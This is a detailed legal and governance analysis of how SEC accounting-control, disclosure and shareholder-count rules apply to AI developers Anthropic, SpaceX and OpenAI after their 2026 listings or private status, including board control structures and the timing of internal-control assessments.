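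Some investors would probably consider such a statement important. In the Morningstar interview *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes described AI agent failures as an operational risk that grows as agents get more autonomy and access to real systems. Rolfes advised investors to check Anthropic's S-1 for disclosures about safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring.

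### The dispute over "internal accounting controls"

The access clause in Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Exchange Act would be a more direct basis for a duty to control model use, because it allows staff to access assets only as management has authorized. In June 2024 the SEC applied that clause to computer security in a settlement with R.R. Donnelley & Sons, a business communications and marketing company.

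Donnelley's intrusion detection system began issuing malware alerts on 29 November 2021. An outside security contractor could also see the alerts. It passed three to Donnelley's staff but failed to pass on at least 20 others about the same activity. The staff looked at the three but did not investigate further or disconnect the infected machines until 23 December, when another company with access to the network warned them. By then, hackers had taken 70 gigabytes of data, including data belonging to 29 of Donnelley's 22,000 clients. Donnelley found no evidence that the hackers had reached its financial systems.

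The SEC (2024) charged Donnelley with failures in disclosure controls and internal accounting controls. The assets it said Donnelley had failed to protect were the company's "information technology systems and networks." Donnelley paid $2,125,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The accounting charge was the first of its kind, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Expands Scope of Internal Accounting Controls in Cybersecurity Breach Settlement* (2024). The SEC based that charge on poor supervision of the contractor, inadequate procedures for reviewing alerts and weak access controls.

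This reading of the statute would have largely covered the researcher. The SEC penalized Donnelley because people did not properly review the suspicious activity it had recorded. A developer with no usage log would have been in a worse position.

Two of the SEC's five commissioners dissented. In *Hey, look, there's a hoof cleaner!*, Peirce and Uyeda (2024) mocked the agency for using the accounting provision as a Swiss Army knife. They based their legal argument on the origin of the statute's wording. In 1977 Congress took the four aims of internal accounting controls, including the one about access to assets, from a 1973 auditing standard. That standard separates accounting controls, which deal with transactions and the assets involved, from administrative controls, which deal with how management reaches its decisions before a transaction. By "safeguarding" assets, its drafters meant protecting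 them against loss from intentional or unintentional errors in processing transactions and handling the related assets.

On this view, the clause covers only assets that are the subject of a company's transactions, with cash the clearest example. Peirce and Uyeda point to a 2018 SEC report on companies whose finance staff wired money to criminals after receiving fake emails. They argue that those were failures of accounting controls because cash left the company through a fraudulent transaction. Donnelley's computers were company property, but at most they processed transactions in other assets. If the SEC could treat them as assets under the clause, it could turn any security practice it disliked into an accounting violation, despite its 2023 assurance that it was not trying to shape how companies manage cybersecurity.

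Donnelley settled, so no court ruled on the SEC's theory in that case. SolarWinds did not settle, and Debevoise's *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024) notes that its case, a month later, was the first in which a federal court could evaluate the theory. Judge Engelmayer rejected it. He read "accounting" as limiting the kind of control Congress had in mind, since the surrounding text concerns transactions, financial statements and recorded assets. On that reading, a badly chosen password is not an accounting problem, even if it does great harm. He added that the SEC's reading would let it regulate the padlocks on a company's storage sheds and the background checks on its night guards.

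Downes, Friedlander and Prager (2024) concluded in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* that the ruling curtailed the SEC's authority to bring such charges. The ruling's logic extends beyond cybersecurity. If a company's controls on passwords are not accounting controls, its controls on how researchers use a model probably aren't either.

Engelmayer also dismissed two other claims that bear on the researcher's case. The SEC said that SolarWinds' disclosure controls were defective because staff had underrated two earlier security incidents, so executives did not hear about them properly. He replied, in effect, that the company had a reasonable system for rating incidents and that people can make mistakes within one. A single overlooked misuse of a model would therefore be weak evidence of defective disclosure controls. He also dismissed the claims over Brown's sub-certifications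 as "logically unsustainable," according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds*.

The rest of the case never reached trial. The two sides told the judge on 2 July 2025 that they had settled in principle, but no settlement followed. On 20 November the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same charges again. It obtained no penalty and no conditions except a waiver of claims against the government, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). The SEC's announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), adds that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

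The question is still formally open, because one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, no appeals court has considered the point, and a future SEC could try again. But the dissenters have the better account of what Congress meant in 1977, and the current SEC shows little interest in the broad reading. According to Mondaq, Uyeda has more recently proposed streamlining Item 106 too.

### Are model weights "assets"?

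A defender of the wide reading could argue that the rules cover model weights more clearly than they cover Donnelley's network. The SEC made a similar argument in its amended complaint against SolarWinds, which, as quoted by Jenner & Block, listed "technology assets, computer code and software for distribution to customers" among the assets to which a company must limit access. An AI developer earns its money by selling access to its models, so its weights are the subject of its transactions in a way that an office network is not. Weights might therefore satisfy even the test that Peirce and Uyeda proposed.

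The argument has some force for a model already on sale, but US accounting rules weaken it. They generally make a company treat research and development as an expense when it spends the money, so a developer may have spent a billion dollars training a model and show little or nothing for it on its balance sheet. (Weights bought in an acquisition can appear there.) Another of the statute's four aims is to have recorded assets compared periodically with existing ones. If the company never recorded the weights as an asset, there is no record to compare them with. The argument is weaker still for an unreleased model, because the company has not yet sold anyone access to it.

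The SolarWinds ruling is a more serious obstacle. Judge Engelmayer would not apply the access clause to the security of Orion, even though it was the company's most important product and customers paid for it. A judge who follows his reasoning is unlikely to apply the clause to model weights.

If a court disagreed with him and held that weights are assets, the clause would require reasonable assurance that people had access to them only with management's authorization. The researcher had that authorization but used the model for the wrong purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court made a similar distinction under the federal computer crime law. It held that a police officer who looked up a license plate for money had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. A court could read the accounting statute more broadly, since management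 can attach conditions to its authorization. Even then, a login system and a written policy might provide reasonable assurance without a usage log.

Employees can also use a model without having access to its weights. When the researcher types a request, the weights stay on the company's servers and she receives only the output. A company could restrict access to the weights to a few engineers and satisfy the strictest reading of the clause without knowing what its staff ask the model to do. The argument that weights are assets is therefore more useful against theft than against misuse.

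### How the rules might help indirectly

The rules could still make the researcher easier to catch. A listed developer has a reason to describe its safeguards accurately, because investors can sue if a false description loses them money. SolarWinds agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit, before the SEC brought its own case. If a draft annual report says that the company monitors internal use, a lawyer reviewing it might ask the research department for proof. If the department had none, the company would have to start monitoring or delete the claim.

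Liability for false statements punishes a company that promises to keep a usage log and doesn't. Its main weakness is that a company can avoid it by saying nothing about logs, which is easier than keeping one. It may also discourage candor inside the company. In its case against SolarWinds, the SEC relied heavily on internal messages and presentations in which employees had described security problems. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared this would "weaponize" honest risk assessments and deter security chiefs from writing weaknesses down. A research manager with the same fear might prefer not to have a usage log that a court could later examine.

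Liability also deters less when regulators bring fewer cases. Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* cites Cornerstone Research data showing a sharp decline in SEC enforcement. The SolarWinds dismissal also ended the claims over the Security Statement, which had survived the 2024 ruling.

Complaint channels depend less on the SEC. A colleague who noticed unexplained jobs running every evening could report them to the company's hotline, perhaps anonymously. If the colleague reported that someone was charging private computing to the research budget, the audit committee's procedure for accounting complaints would arguably cover it, even though the sum was small. But without a log, a colleague would have little to notice. Someone who did notice might also hesitate to accuse a senior researcher, since SOX might not protect them from retaliation.

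The most promising indirect effect is that companies get into the habit of documenting their controls. To support the yearly assessment of ICFR, a company writes down who may approve what, keeps records of those approvals, and has someone test the controls. Finance and research staff often log in through the same system, so what the company does to satisfy its financial auditor, such as promptly removing former employees' accounts, can also protect its models. Internal auditors who already test controls on payments could learn to do the same for model use.

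No securities rule requires companies to audit how their employees use frontier models. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where all five of the listed US developers or their parents trade, does not. Companies that have internal auditors can choose what they examine. Each system that managers include in the assessment of internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) adds to the cost of testing, so they have good reason to leave out systems that do not feed the accounts. The computers that researchers use to work with frontier models would be obvious ones to exclude.

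## When do the rules begin to bind Anthropic and SpaceX, and who on their boards enforces them?

Some of the rules already bind both companies, but neither company has to publish an assessment of its internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) until early 2028, when it files its annual report for fiscal 2027. Current rules require the auditor's opinion on those controls in the same report, but a pending SEC proposal would probably delay that opinion until early 2032.

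The independent directors on each company's audit committee are the main internal enforcers of the rules. At SpaceX, those directors owe their seats to Elon Musk. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board.

### Duties that began with the listing

Since listing in June and November 2026, respectively, SpaceX and Anthropic have had to keep accurate books, maintain internal accounting controls and report material cybersecurity incidents. Their employees also gained legal protection from retaliation for reporting securities fraud. If SpaceX had fired an accountant in July for making such a report, the accountant would have had a claim under SOX, which probably would not have been true in May.

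Officers sign certificates for each periodic report, so the date of the first certificates depends on which months the prospectus covered. SpaceX's prospectus had accounts up to 31 March, so its first 10-Q covered the June quarter and was due by 14 August. The next was due by 16 November. For each report, Musk and the chief financial officer had to sign certificates, and management had to state whether the disclosure controls worked. Until a new company's first management assessment, its officers may leave out the part of the certificate taking responsibility for designing ICFR.

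Anthropic's officers have longer to wait before they must first certify its disclosure controls. The SEC does not accept a prospectus with accounts that are 135 or more days old. Anthropic priced its shares 141 days after the end of June, so it also needed accounts for the September quarter, which took the place of a 10-Q. Its first periodic report will therefore be the 10-K for 2026, due by 31 March 2027. In the meantime, investors who relied on a false prospectus can sue.

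SpaceX's first 10-K is due on the same day. Each company's first 10-K will include its first Item 106 disclosure, the yearly description of how it manages cybersecurity risk, because an S-1 does not require one.

### Why the first assessment comes in early 2028

A newly listed company may leave both the management assessment and the auditor attestation out of its first annual report, as long as it states that it has done so under a transition period for new companies. The SEC introduced this allowance in 2006 so that companies would not have to prepare a first assessment while still handling the work of an IPO. An assessment takes months because managers must document each control, test it and fix what fails.

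The management assessment is therefore due with the second annual report. SpaceX's fiscal year ends on 31 December. Anthropic's appears to as well, since Mowshowitz puts the end of its third quarter 26 days before its 26 October filing, which is 30 September. For both companies, the second report covers fiscal 2027.

Attestation has a separate test, which both companies will meet when they become large accelerated filers. The SEC's May proposal, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), explains that companies check that status at the end of each fiscal year. At the end of 2026, SpaceX will have been reporting for less than seven months and Anthropic for about six weeks, both well short of the required 12 months. At the end of 2027, SpaceX will have been reporting for 18 months and Anthropic for 13, and each will have filed the necessary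 annual report. Their floats will be large enough, because each company sold more than $70 billion of shares in its offering.

Anthropic will pass the 12-month test by only six weeks. If it had listed in January 2027 instead, its auditor could have waited another year to issue a first opinion on ICFR.

Both companies left the "emerging growth company" box unchecked on their S-1s. Congress created that category in 2012 for companies with annual revenue below a set limit, now $1.235 billion. An emerging growth company needs no attestation for up to five years after its IPO and may disclose less about its past accounts and its executives' pay. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Mowshowitz, so it was far too large to qualify.

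Leaving the emerging growth company box unchecked makes little difference to attestation, because a company loses that status when it becomes a large accelerated filer, and both companies will do that at the end of 2027. The choice mainly affected their prospectuses, which had to meet the full disclosure requirements.

| Step | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Became a reporting company | June 2026 | November 2026 |
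| First officers' certificates | 10-Q for the June 2026 quarter, due 14 August 2026 | 10-K for 2026, due 31 March 2027 |
| First annual report, with no ICFR assessment required | 10-K for 2026, due 31 March 2027 | 10-K for 2026, due 31 March 2027 |
| Deadline for a fully independent audit committee | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| First management assessment | 10-K for 2027, due 29 February 2028 | 10-K for 2027, due 29 February 2028 |
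| First auditor attestation, current rules | 10-K for 2027, due 29 February 2028 | 10-K for 2027, due 29 February 2028 |
| First auditor attestation, if the SEC adopts its proposal | 10-K for 2031, filed in early 2032 | 10-K for 2031, filed in early 2032 |

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before the company's shares began trading, states that investors should expect both the management report and the attestation with the second annual report. This matches the dates under the current rules. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027 and also uses the calendar year, its first assessment would come in early 2029, a year after SpaceX's.

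Because the assessment covers controls only as of the end of the fiscal year, it can miss earlier problems. Suppose that in October 2026 an engineer at one of these companies found that she could charge her private computing to a customer's account. If the company closed the gap by December 2027, management could truthfully report effective controls two months later without mentioning the gap. The long lead time gives companies a good reason to fix problems early, but investors may never learn that those problems existed.

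SEC staff also let management leave a newly acquired business out of the assessment for up to a year after the purchase. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so that allowance will have expired by the end of 2027, and the first assessment should cover the AI business.

### How the SEC's proposal would change the dates

Both companies would meet the proposed $2 billion float threshold, but SpaceX will not have the required 60 months of reporting history until June 2031, and Anthropic until November 2031. Both would therefore first need an attestation for fiscal 2031, four years later than under the current rules. Until then, investors would have only management's assessment, unless the companies paid for an attestation voluntarily.

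The SEC does not appear to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026. Georgiev (2026), a University of Miami law professor who wrote to the SEC about the proposal in July, points out that companies already classed as large accelerated filers would have to qualify again under the new test. If the change took effect after early 2028, SpaceX and Anthropic might each publish one or two attestations and then be free to stop.

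According to Georgiev, the proposal would exempt companies outside the top category from including risk factors in their periodic reports, as well as from attestation. Risk factors are the passages that warn investors about what could go wrong. They are a natural place for a developer to mention that an employee might steal or misuse a model. SpaceX and Anthropic included risk factors in their prospectuses, but under the proposal they might not have to update them until 2032.

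The SEC gives several reasons for the change. Companies now have to check every year which of several overlapping categories they fall into, and the thresholds for entering a category differ from those for leaving it. A 2025 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that large companies spend more on complying with Section 404 but that small ones bear a greater burden relative to their size. At an SEC forum in March 2026, participants complained that a company's float on a single day can determine whether it needs an attestation, which makes the cost hard to plan for. The SEC hopes that lighter rules will encourage more companies to list, giving investors more choice and information.

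That last argument deserves some weight for AI developers. If lighter rules in its first five years as a public company persuaded OpenAI to list sooner, the public would get a management assessment that it does not get now. But the known reasons for OpenAI's delay concern safety, market conditions and freedom from shareholders, not the cost of an auditor's opinion on ICFR.

The SEC's separate proposal on half-yearly reports would not move the dates for the yearly assessment and attestation.

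### Georgiev's objections

Georgiev favors simpler categories but urged the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form. By his count, about 1,600 companies that now provide an attestation would no longer have to, a cut of 58%. About 81% of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis would fall under the lighter rules. He argues that Congress designed emerging growth status as a temporary on-ramp, while the proposal would let a company use the lighter rules for as long as it stays below the new thresholds.

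His best examples are large companies that recently separated from larger ones. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, has a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. It already has an auditor's opinion on its ICFR, but the proposal would stop requiring one because GE Vernova has filed reports under its own name for less than 60 months, although it was part of General Electric, a reporting company for decades. Georgiev calls this "de-seasoning." Reddit, with a float of $21 billion, would also be exempt.

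The SEC answers that the companies still covered would account for the vast majority of the stock market's value. By its figures, large accelerated filers made up 35.4% of reporting companies in 2024 and 98.82% of the total public float. Georgiev replies that this is the wrong measure because it treats investors as if they owned a slice of the whole market, while the disclosure rules are meant to inform people about each company.

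The proposal's higher float threshold would mostly exempt companies that are small by stock-market standards, while its 60-month condition would exempt very large ones. The most striking examples would be SpaceX and Anthropic, which together were worth more than $3 trillion at their offering prices.

Georgiev also doubts the SEC's economic reasoning. He finds the evidence that compliance costs keep companies private "mixed at best." Several studies he considers strong attribute the decline in small IPOs mainly to large investors' preferences and the advantages of selling a young company to a bigger one.

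Georgiev also questions whether the SEC has the power to make the change. In 2010 Congress added Section 404(c) to SOX, which exempts a company from attestation if it is neither an "accelerated filer" nor a "large accelerated filer" as SEC rules define those terms. The SEC can therefore change who needs an attestation by rewriting those definitions. Georgiev argues that a change this large may fall under the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic or political importance. The SEC does have a precedent from 2020, when it narrowed the same definitions on a much smaller scale, exempting some low-revenue companies.

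Unlike GE Vernova, SpaceX and Anthropic are new to reporting, which supports the SEC's position because they need more time to build their controls. But the current rules already give SpaceX 18 months and Anthropic 13 before the date of their first assessment, and neither is short of money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) puts the sum Anthropic expected to keep from its offering and a private sale of shares at about $117 billion. The complaints about limited staff and budgets that the SEC heard at its forum do not fit a company with that much money. Georgiev's proposal for a much shorter waiting period would not apply to either company, because it covers large spin-offs and neither is one.

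### What the prospectuses disclose about controls and insiders

SpaceX told investors in its June filing that it could not rule out a material weakness in its internal controls, though it reported none. It said it had no comprehensive documentation of those controls and had not yet tested them to the standard of Section 404. It had found deficiencies, which it did not describe, and warned that it might not fix others in time for the deadline.

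Companies often include such warnings before they list, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence that anything was wrong with the accounts. It is more significant that a company about to be worth well over $1 trillion had not documented all the controls behind its financial statements, which it had not needed to do while private.

The AI business was further behind. SpaceX described xAI as an early-stage company at the time of the purchase and said it was giving the business a management team, an organizational structure and "controls and procedures appropriate for a larger organization like ours." It added that "many of these steps are not yet complete." The filing does not specify whether these procedures include rules on how staff use unreleased versions of Grok, but a business that is still deciding who reports to whom may struggle to identify who approved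 a particular use of a model.

SpaceX also warned that employees could misappropriate its trade secrets and that it might not detect unauthorized use of its intellectual property. This warning is about losing a competitive advantage, so it would cover an engineer who took model weights to a rival. It fits less well with the researcher who ran a model in the evenings for her brother's business, since she took nothing away. Elsewhere, SpaceX treats internal use of its computers as a question of how much capacity to keep for its own AI work and how much to sell to customers, one of which is Anthropic.

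Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as showing that the company still plans to host embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei promised in September to give these outsiders employee-level access. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic made its other proposals for slowing AI development depend on the rest of the industry joining in.

A promise in a prospectus carries more legal risk than one in a blog post or a speech. Federal law protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies from private lawsuits, but it excludes those made in an IPO. If Anthropic had told investors about the evaluators' access while planning to restrict it, shareholders could sue. They would have a much weaker case if Anthropic had meant the promise and changed its mind a year later.

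### Which board rules a controlled company may skip

SpaceX and Anthropic are both controlled companies under Nasdaq's rules. The term covers a listed company in which one person, or a group acting together, has more than half the votes for directors. SpaceX lists what such a company may do without:

- a majority of independent directors on the board
- an independent committee, or independent directors, to choose or recommend candidates for the board
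- a fully independent committee to set executives' pay
- yearly evaluations of those two committees

SpaceX said that it would use some of these exemptions and did not expect its pay and nominating committees to be fully independent.

The audit committee is not on the list because federal law requires one, no matter who controls a company's votes. Nasdaq can excuse companies from the other rules because it wrote them. Musk cannot sit on SpaceX's audit committee, and neither Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nor Daniela Amodei, its president, can sit on Anthropic's.

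Rule 10A-3 also gives new companies a phase-in. The audit committee must have one independent member at the time of listing, an independent majority within 90 days and only independent members within a year. The deadline for full independence is June 2027 for SpaceX and November 2027 for Anthropic. Both deadlines fall before the company's first ICFR assessment date, so a fully independent committee should oversee at least the end of that work.

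Under the rule, directors' independence depends on their fees and affiliations, not on who put them on the board. SpaceX acknowledges that some of its directors may have conflicts of interest because they also work for or sit on the boards of other companies connected to Musk.

If the audit committee of a controlled company suspected the controlling shareholder's closest aide of using an unreleased model to read a competitor's email, it could hire lawyers at the company's expense without asking the shareholder. If the lawyers confirmed the suspicion, the committee could tell the auditor and the SEC. But the shareholder controls the votes and could then replace the committee's members with other people who met the legal test of independence, so using these powers against the shareholder would take some courage.

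### SpaceX: one shareholder chooses the board

Musk has unusually secure control of SpaceX's board. SpaceX's Class A shares, the kind it sold to the public, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. In its June filing, SpaceX expected Musk to have 82.4% of the votes after the offering, slightly below the roughly 85% in some news reports. Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors by themselves, and only they can remove Musk from the board or as chief executive and chairman.

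The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, objected to both arrangements in a letter to the company three days before trading began (CII, 2026). It noted that the right to elect 51% of the board would last as long as a single Class B share existed. Class B shares generally convert to Class A shares when sold, so Musk's portion of the total vote would shrink if he sold heavily. But whoever held most of the remaining Class B shares, however few, could still elect most of the directors.

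Other shareholders can do little if the board neglects its duties. The usual remedy is a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas and, as a 2025 state law allows, its bylaws limit such suits to shareholders who together hold at least 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. They would also have to prove something close to deliberate wrongdoing, such as fraud or a knowing violation of law. Directors who were merely careless about how staff used the company's models would probably not be liable.

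Shareholder proposals at SpaceX face a similar barrier. A group must have held 3% of the voting shares for at least six months and must seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. The Alphabet shareholders who sought a commitment on AI oversight in 2024 got a vote on it, but they would have struggled to get the question onto the ballot at SpaceX.

### Meta and Alphabet: founders with extra votes

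Meta and Alphabet, which have been listed for longer, also give their founders outsized control, though by simpler means. Meta's Class B shares have ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg holds enough of them to control a majority of the votes. Alphabet has three classes of stock, with one vote, ten votes and no vote per share, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a majority only together. Microsoft has a single class of shares and no controlling shareholder.

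| Company | Who has most of the votes | Who can elect most of the board |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk, with about 82% | Musk, through Class B shares |
| Anthropic | Seven founders, with 50.1% through one Class F share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through Class T stock |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Page and Brin, if they vote together |
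| Microsoft | No single holder | Shareholders generally |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces parts of Anthropic's share structure to these companies and counts five classes of stock, only one of which is for sale. Anthropic's founders needed something different from the usual ten-vote shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that the seven founders own modest, roughly equal stakes, so their ordinary shares would have given them limited voting power.

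The solution was the single Class F share, held by a company the founders jointly own. It has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many shares Anthropic issues, and no claim on profits. A founder at Meta or SpaceX who sells most of his stock loses votes, but on these terms Anthropic's founders could sell their ordinary shares and keep the same voting power. A fall in the share price might therefore do less to discipline them.

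### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, has the power to choose most of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic as outside lawyers, described the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a way to help ensure that AI develops safely. According to Anthropic, its special Class T stock generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders' 50.1% share counts toward the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic is therefore a controlled company whose controlling holder does not elect most of the board.

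*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a user of the LessWrong forum, lists the members of the seven-seat board as of early October. They were Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected, and three directors chosen by the Trust: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The Trust's fourth seat was vacant. Nasdaq generally requires at least three people on an audit committee, and the Amodeis, as executives, would not qualify. If the board's makeup hasn't changed, at least two members of the committee must be directors the Trust chose.

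The trustees' lack of shares is probably an advantage for internal controls. Trustees lose nothing when the company discloses an embarrassing weakness, so the Trust has less reason than most shareholders to prefer directors who defer to management. Its members also come from outside the industry's usual circles. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported the latest appointment in October.

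But Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees, who have their own class of voting stock, side with them. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take over after that. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not one focused on AI safety. Governance-minded directors without that focus may be well suited to questioning an auditor but less sure what to ask about the use of an unreleased model.

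It is also unclear who would hold the trustees to account. Before Anthropic filed its S-1, loops noted that the trust agreement was not public and that the Trust did not have to file public reports of its own. Fortune (2026) quoted Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, on a similar problem at Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's but could not easily remove its independent directors. The directors could do whatever they wanted, he said, no matter how much damage it did to Unilever.

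OpenAI's history suggests the opposite danger, that guardians with full legal power may be unable to use it. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Anthropic's trustees could face the same pressure if their directors tried to discipline a popular founder, and after a stock listing, a falling share price would add to it.

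## How does OpenAI stay outside SEC reporting, and what does it avoid?

OpenAI stays outside SEC reporting because it has not listed its shares or completed a registered public offering, and apparently has too few shareholders to trigger Section 12(g) of the Exchange Act. The shareholder count leaves out most of the people who are likely to have a stake in the company. OpenAI therefore avoids all the periodic reports and control duties of a reporting company. It has voluntarily adopted rough equivalents of a few of them but publishes no assessment of its internal control over financial reporting (ICFR).

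A company chooses whether to list or to sell registered shares. Section 12(g) can make it report against its wishes.

### How the Section 12(g) test works

Congress added Section 12(g) in 1964 so that companies with many shareholders would publish the same reports whether or not an exchange listed their stock. A company applies the test on the last day of each fiscal year:

1. It adds up its assets. If they come to $10 million or less, it need not go further.
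2. It counts the holders of record of each class of its shares. A holder of record is a person or organization that the company's own records name as an owner.
3. It works out how many of those holders are not accredited investors. Most institutions are accredited, and so are people with a net worth above $1 million (not counting their home) or an income above $200,000 in each of the last two years.

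The company must register a class of shares that has at least 2,000 holders of record, or at least 500 who are not accredited. It has 120 days from the end of the year to do so, according to the SEC's 2016 release *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements*. Registration brings the full reporting duties but does not require the company to list or sell shares.

Investors can lose their accredited status, so a company needs a reasonable belief about each investor's status at the end of the year. A shareholder who was a millionaire in 2021 and is now broke could count toward the limit of 500. Some companies and lawyers asked the SEC to let a company rely on what its investors had said when they bought their shares, but the SEC refused because that information could be decades old.

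OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, which puts it far above the asset threshold, so whether it must register depends on its number of holders of record. It does not publish that number, but it has not registered, which implies that it believes it is below both limits. If its fiscal year ends on 31 December, the next count is weeks away, and if it exceeded either limit then, it would have until 30 April 2027 to register.

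### Shareholders who do not count

Employees are the largest group that a company may leave out of its count of record holders. The current rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Definition of securities “held of record”*, lets a company exclude people who received their shares as pay in a transaction exempt from registration. The company can still exclude them after they leave, and it can also exclude relatives who receive the shares from them as a gift or in a divorce.

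The exclusion also covers shares that employees receive in exchange for earlier ones. That probably helped OpenAI in October 2025, when it reorganized as a public benefit corporation and its employees' profit-sharing units became ordinary stock.

The exclusion generally ends when an employee sells the shares. An outside buyer becomes a holder of record whom the company must count.

Pooled investment also keeps the number of holders of record low. Investors often buy into private companies through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity that collects their money and holds the shares in its own name. An organization counts as one holder, however many people have money in it. SEC staff confirmed in a 2008 interpretation, which PwC reproduces, that a company need not count the people behind its holders of record.

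The numbers below describe an invented AI developer with a single class of shares.

| Who has a stake | People and organizations | Holders of record that count |
|---|---|---|
| Current and former employees with shares from their pay | 6,000 | 0 |
| Clients of 20 pooled vehicles, with 250 clients in each | 5,000 | 20 |
| Funds, companies and wealthy people who own shares directly | 300 | 300 |
| Outsiders who bought shares from employees | 40 | 40 |
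| **Total** | **11,340** | **360** |

More than 11,000 people and organizations would gain if this company did well, but it has only 360 holders under Section 12(g). If 15 of the 40 outsiders are not accredited and all the other counted holders are, the company is well below both limits.

Sales by employees could change that quickly. If 1,640 employees each sold some shares to a different outsider, the count would reach 2,000. If none of the buyers were accredited, the first 485 sales would be enough. If the company bought the shares instead, the count would stay at 360.

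### How OpenAI controls who becomes a shareholder

OpenAI (2025) warns that nobody can transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any transfer without that consent is void. The warning explicitly covers special purpose vehicles (SPVs), tokens that represent shares, and forward contracts, in which a shareholder typically promises to hand over shares later.

Anthropic (2026) published a similar warning in February, while it was still private, and said it would not recognize the buyer in an unapproved sale as a stockholder. Unrecognized buyers never appear in the company's records, so they do not add to the count. Companies also restrict sales for other reasons, such as keeping competitors from buying in.

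On 11 May 2026 both companies warned investors about unauthorized deals, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles*. Instead of buying shares, some SPVs sign a contract with an approved shareholder, who passes on the gains. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) describes these contracts as nearly impossible for a company to police. They may be bad for the people who buy into them, but they don't bring the company closer to the limit, because its records still show only the approved shareholder.

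OpenAI organizes share sales for employees who want cash but cannot sell freely. In August 2026 it bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to unnamed people cited in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. In past sales, OpenAI had invited investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank to buy the shares.

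Both methods keep the number of holders low. When thousands of employees sell shares to one fund, the sale adds at most one holder, and a buyback adds none. OpenAI's main fundraising also adds few holders. 凤凰网's *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (2026) reports that 25 institutions and companies invested in the $122 billion round, so the round would have added at most 25 holders.

A low count may be a side effect of the buyback rather than its purpose. The reported aim was to let employees sell some of their stock before a possible IPO. But employees' demand for cash used to be one of the main pressures on a company to list, and company-run sales reduce that pressure.

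### The rule against evasion

SEC Rule 12g5-1(b)(3) is supposed to stop companies from using investment vehicles to reduce their shareholder count. If a company "knows or has reason to know" that a way of holding its shares is used primarily to avoid the reporting requirements, it must count the investors behind the vehicle.

The SEC has rarely used the rule. In 2011 its chair, Mary Schapiro, told Representative Darrell Issa that her staff knew of only one court opinion interpreting it, according to Cohen & Gresser's *The Increasingly Public Market for Private Companies*. In that case, a company's employees held shares through a trust with hundreds of beneficiaries, and the court found that the trust was not a device to avoid counting the beneficiaries.

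Congress asked the SEC in 2012 whether it needed stronger powers to enforce the rule. SEC staff concluded that its existing powers were adequate, according to Holland & Knight's *JOBS Act Section 504 Report* (2012). They thought higher limits might give companies less reason to evade the test, but said it was too early to judge.

The SEC would probably struggle to use the rule against OpenAI. The company knows that SPVs exist, since it warns people about them, but it forbids unauthorized ones. An SPV also usually has an ordinary commercial purpose, such as letting people invest less than the company's minimum, so the SEC would find it hard to show that the SPV's main purpose was to avoid reporting.

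### Google, Facebook and the 2012 change

The test used to be much stricter. Until 2012, a company with more than $10 million in assets had to register once it had 500 holders of record, accredited or not, including employees who had received their shares as pay.

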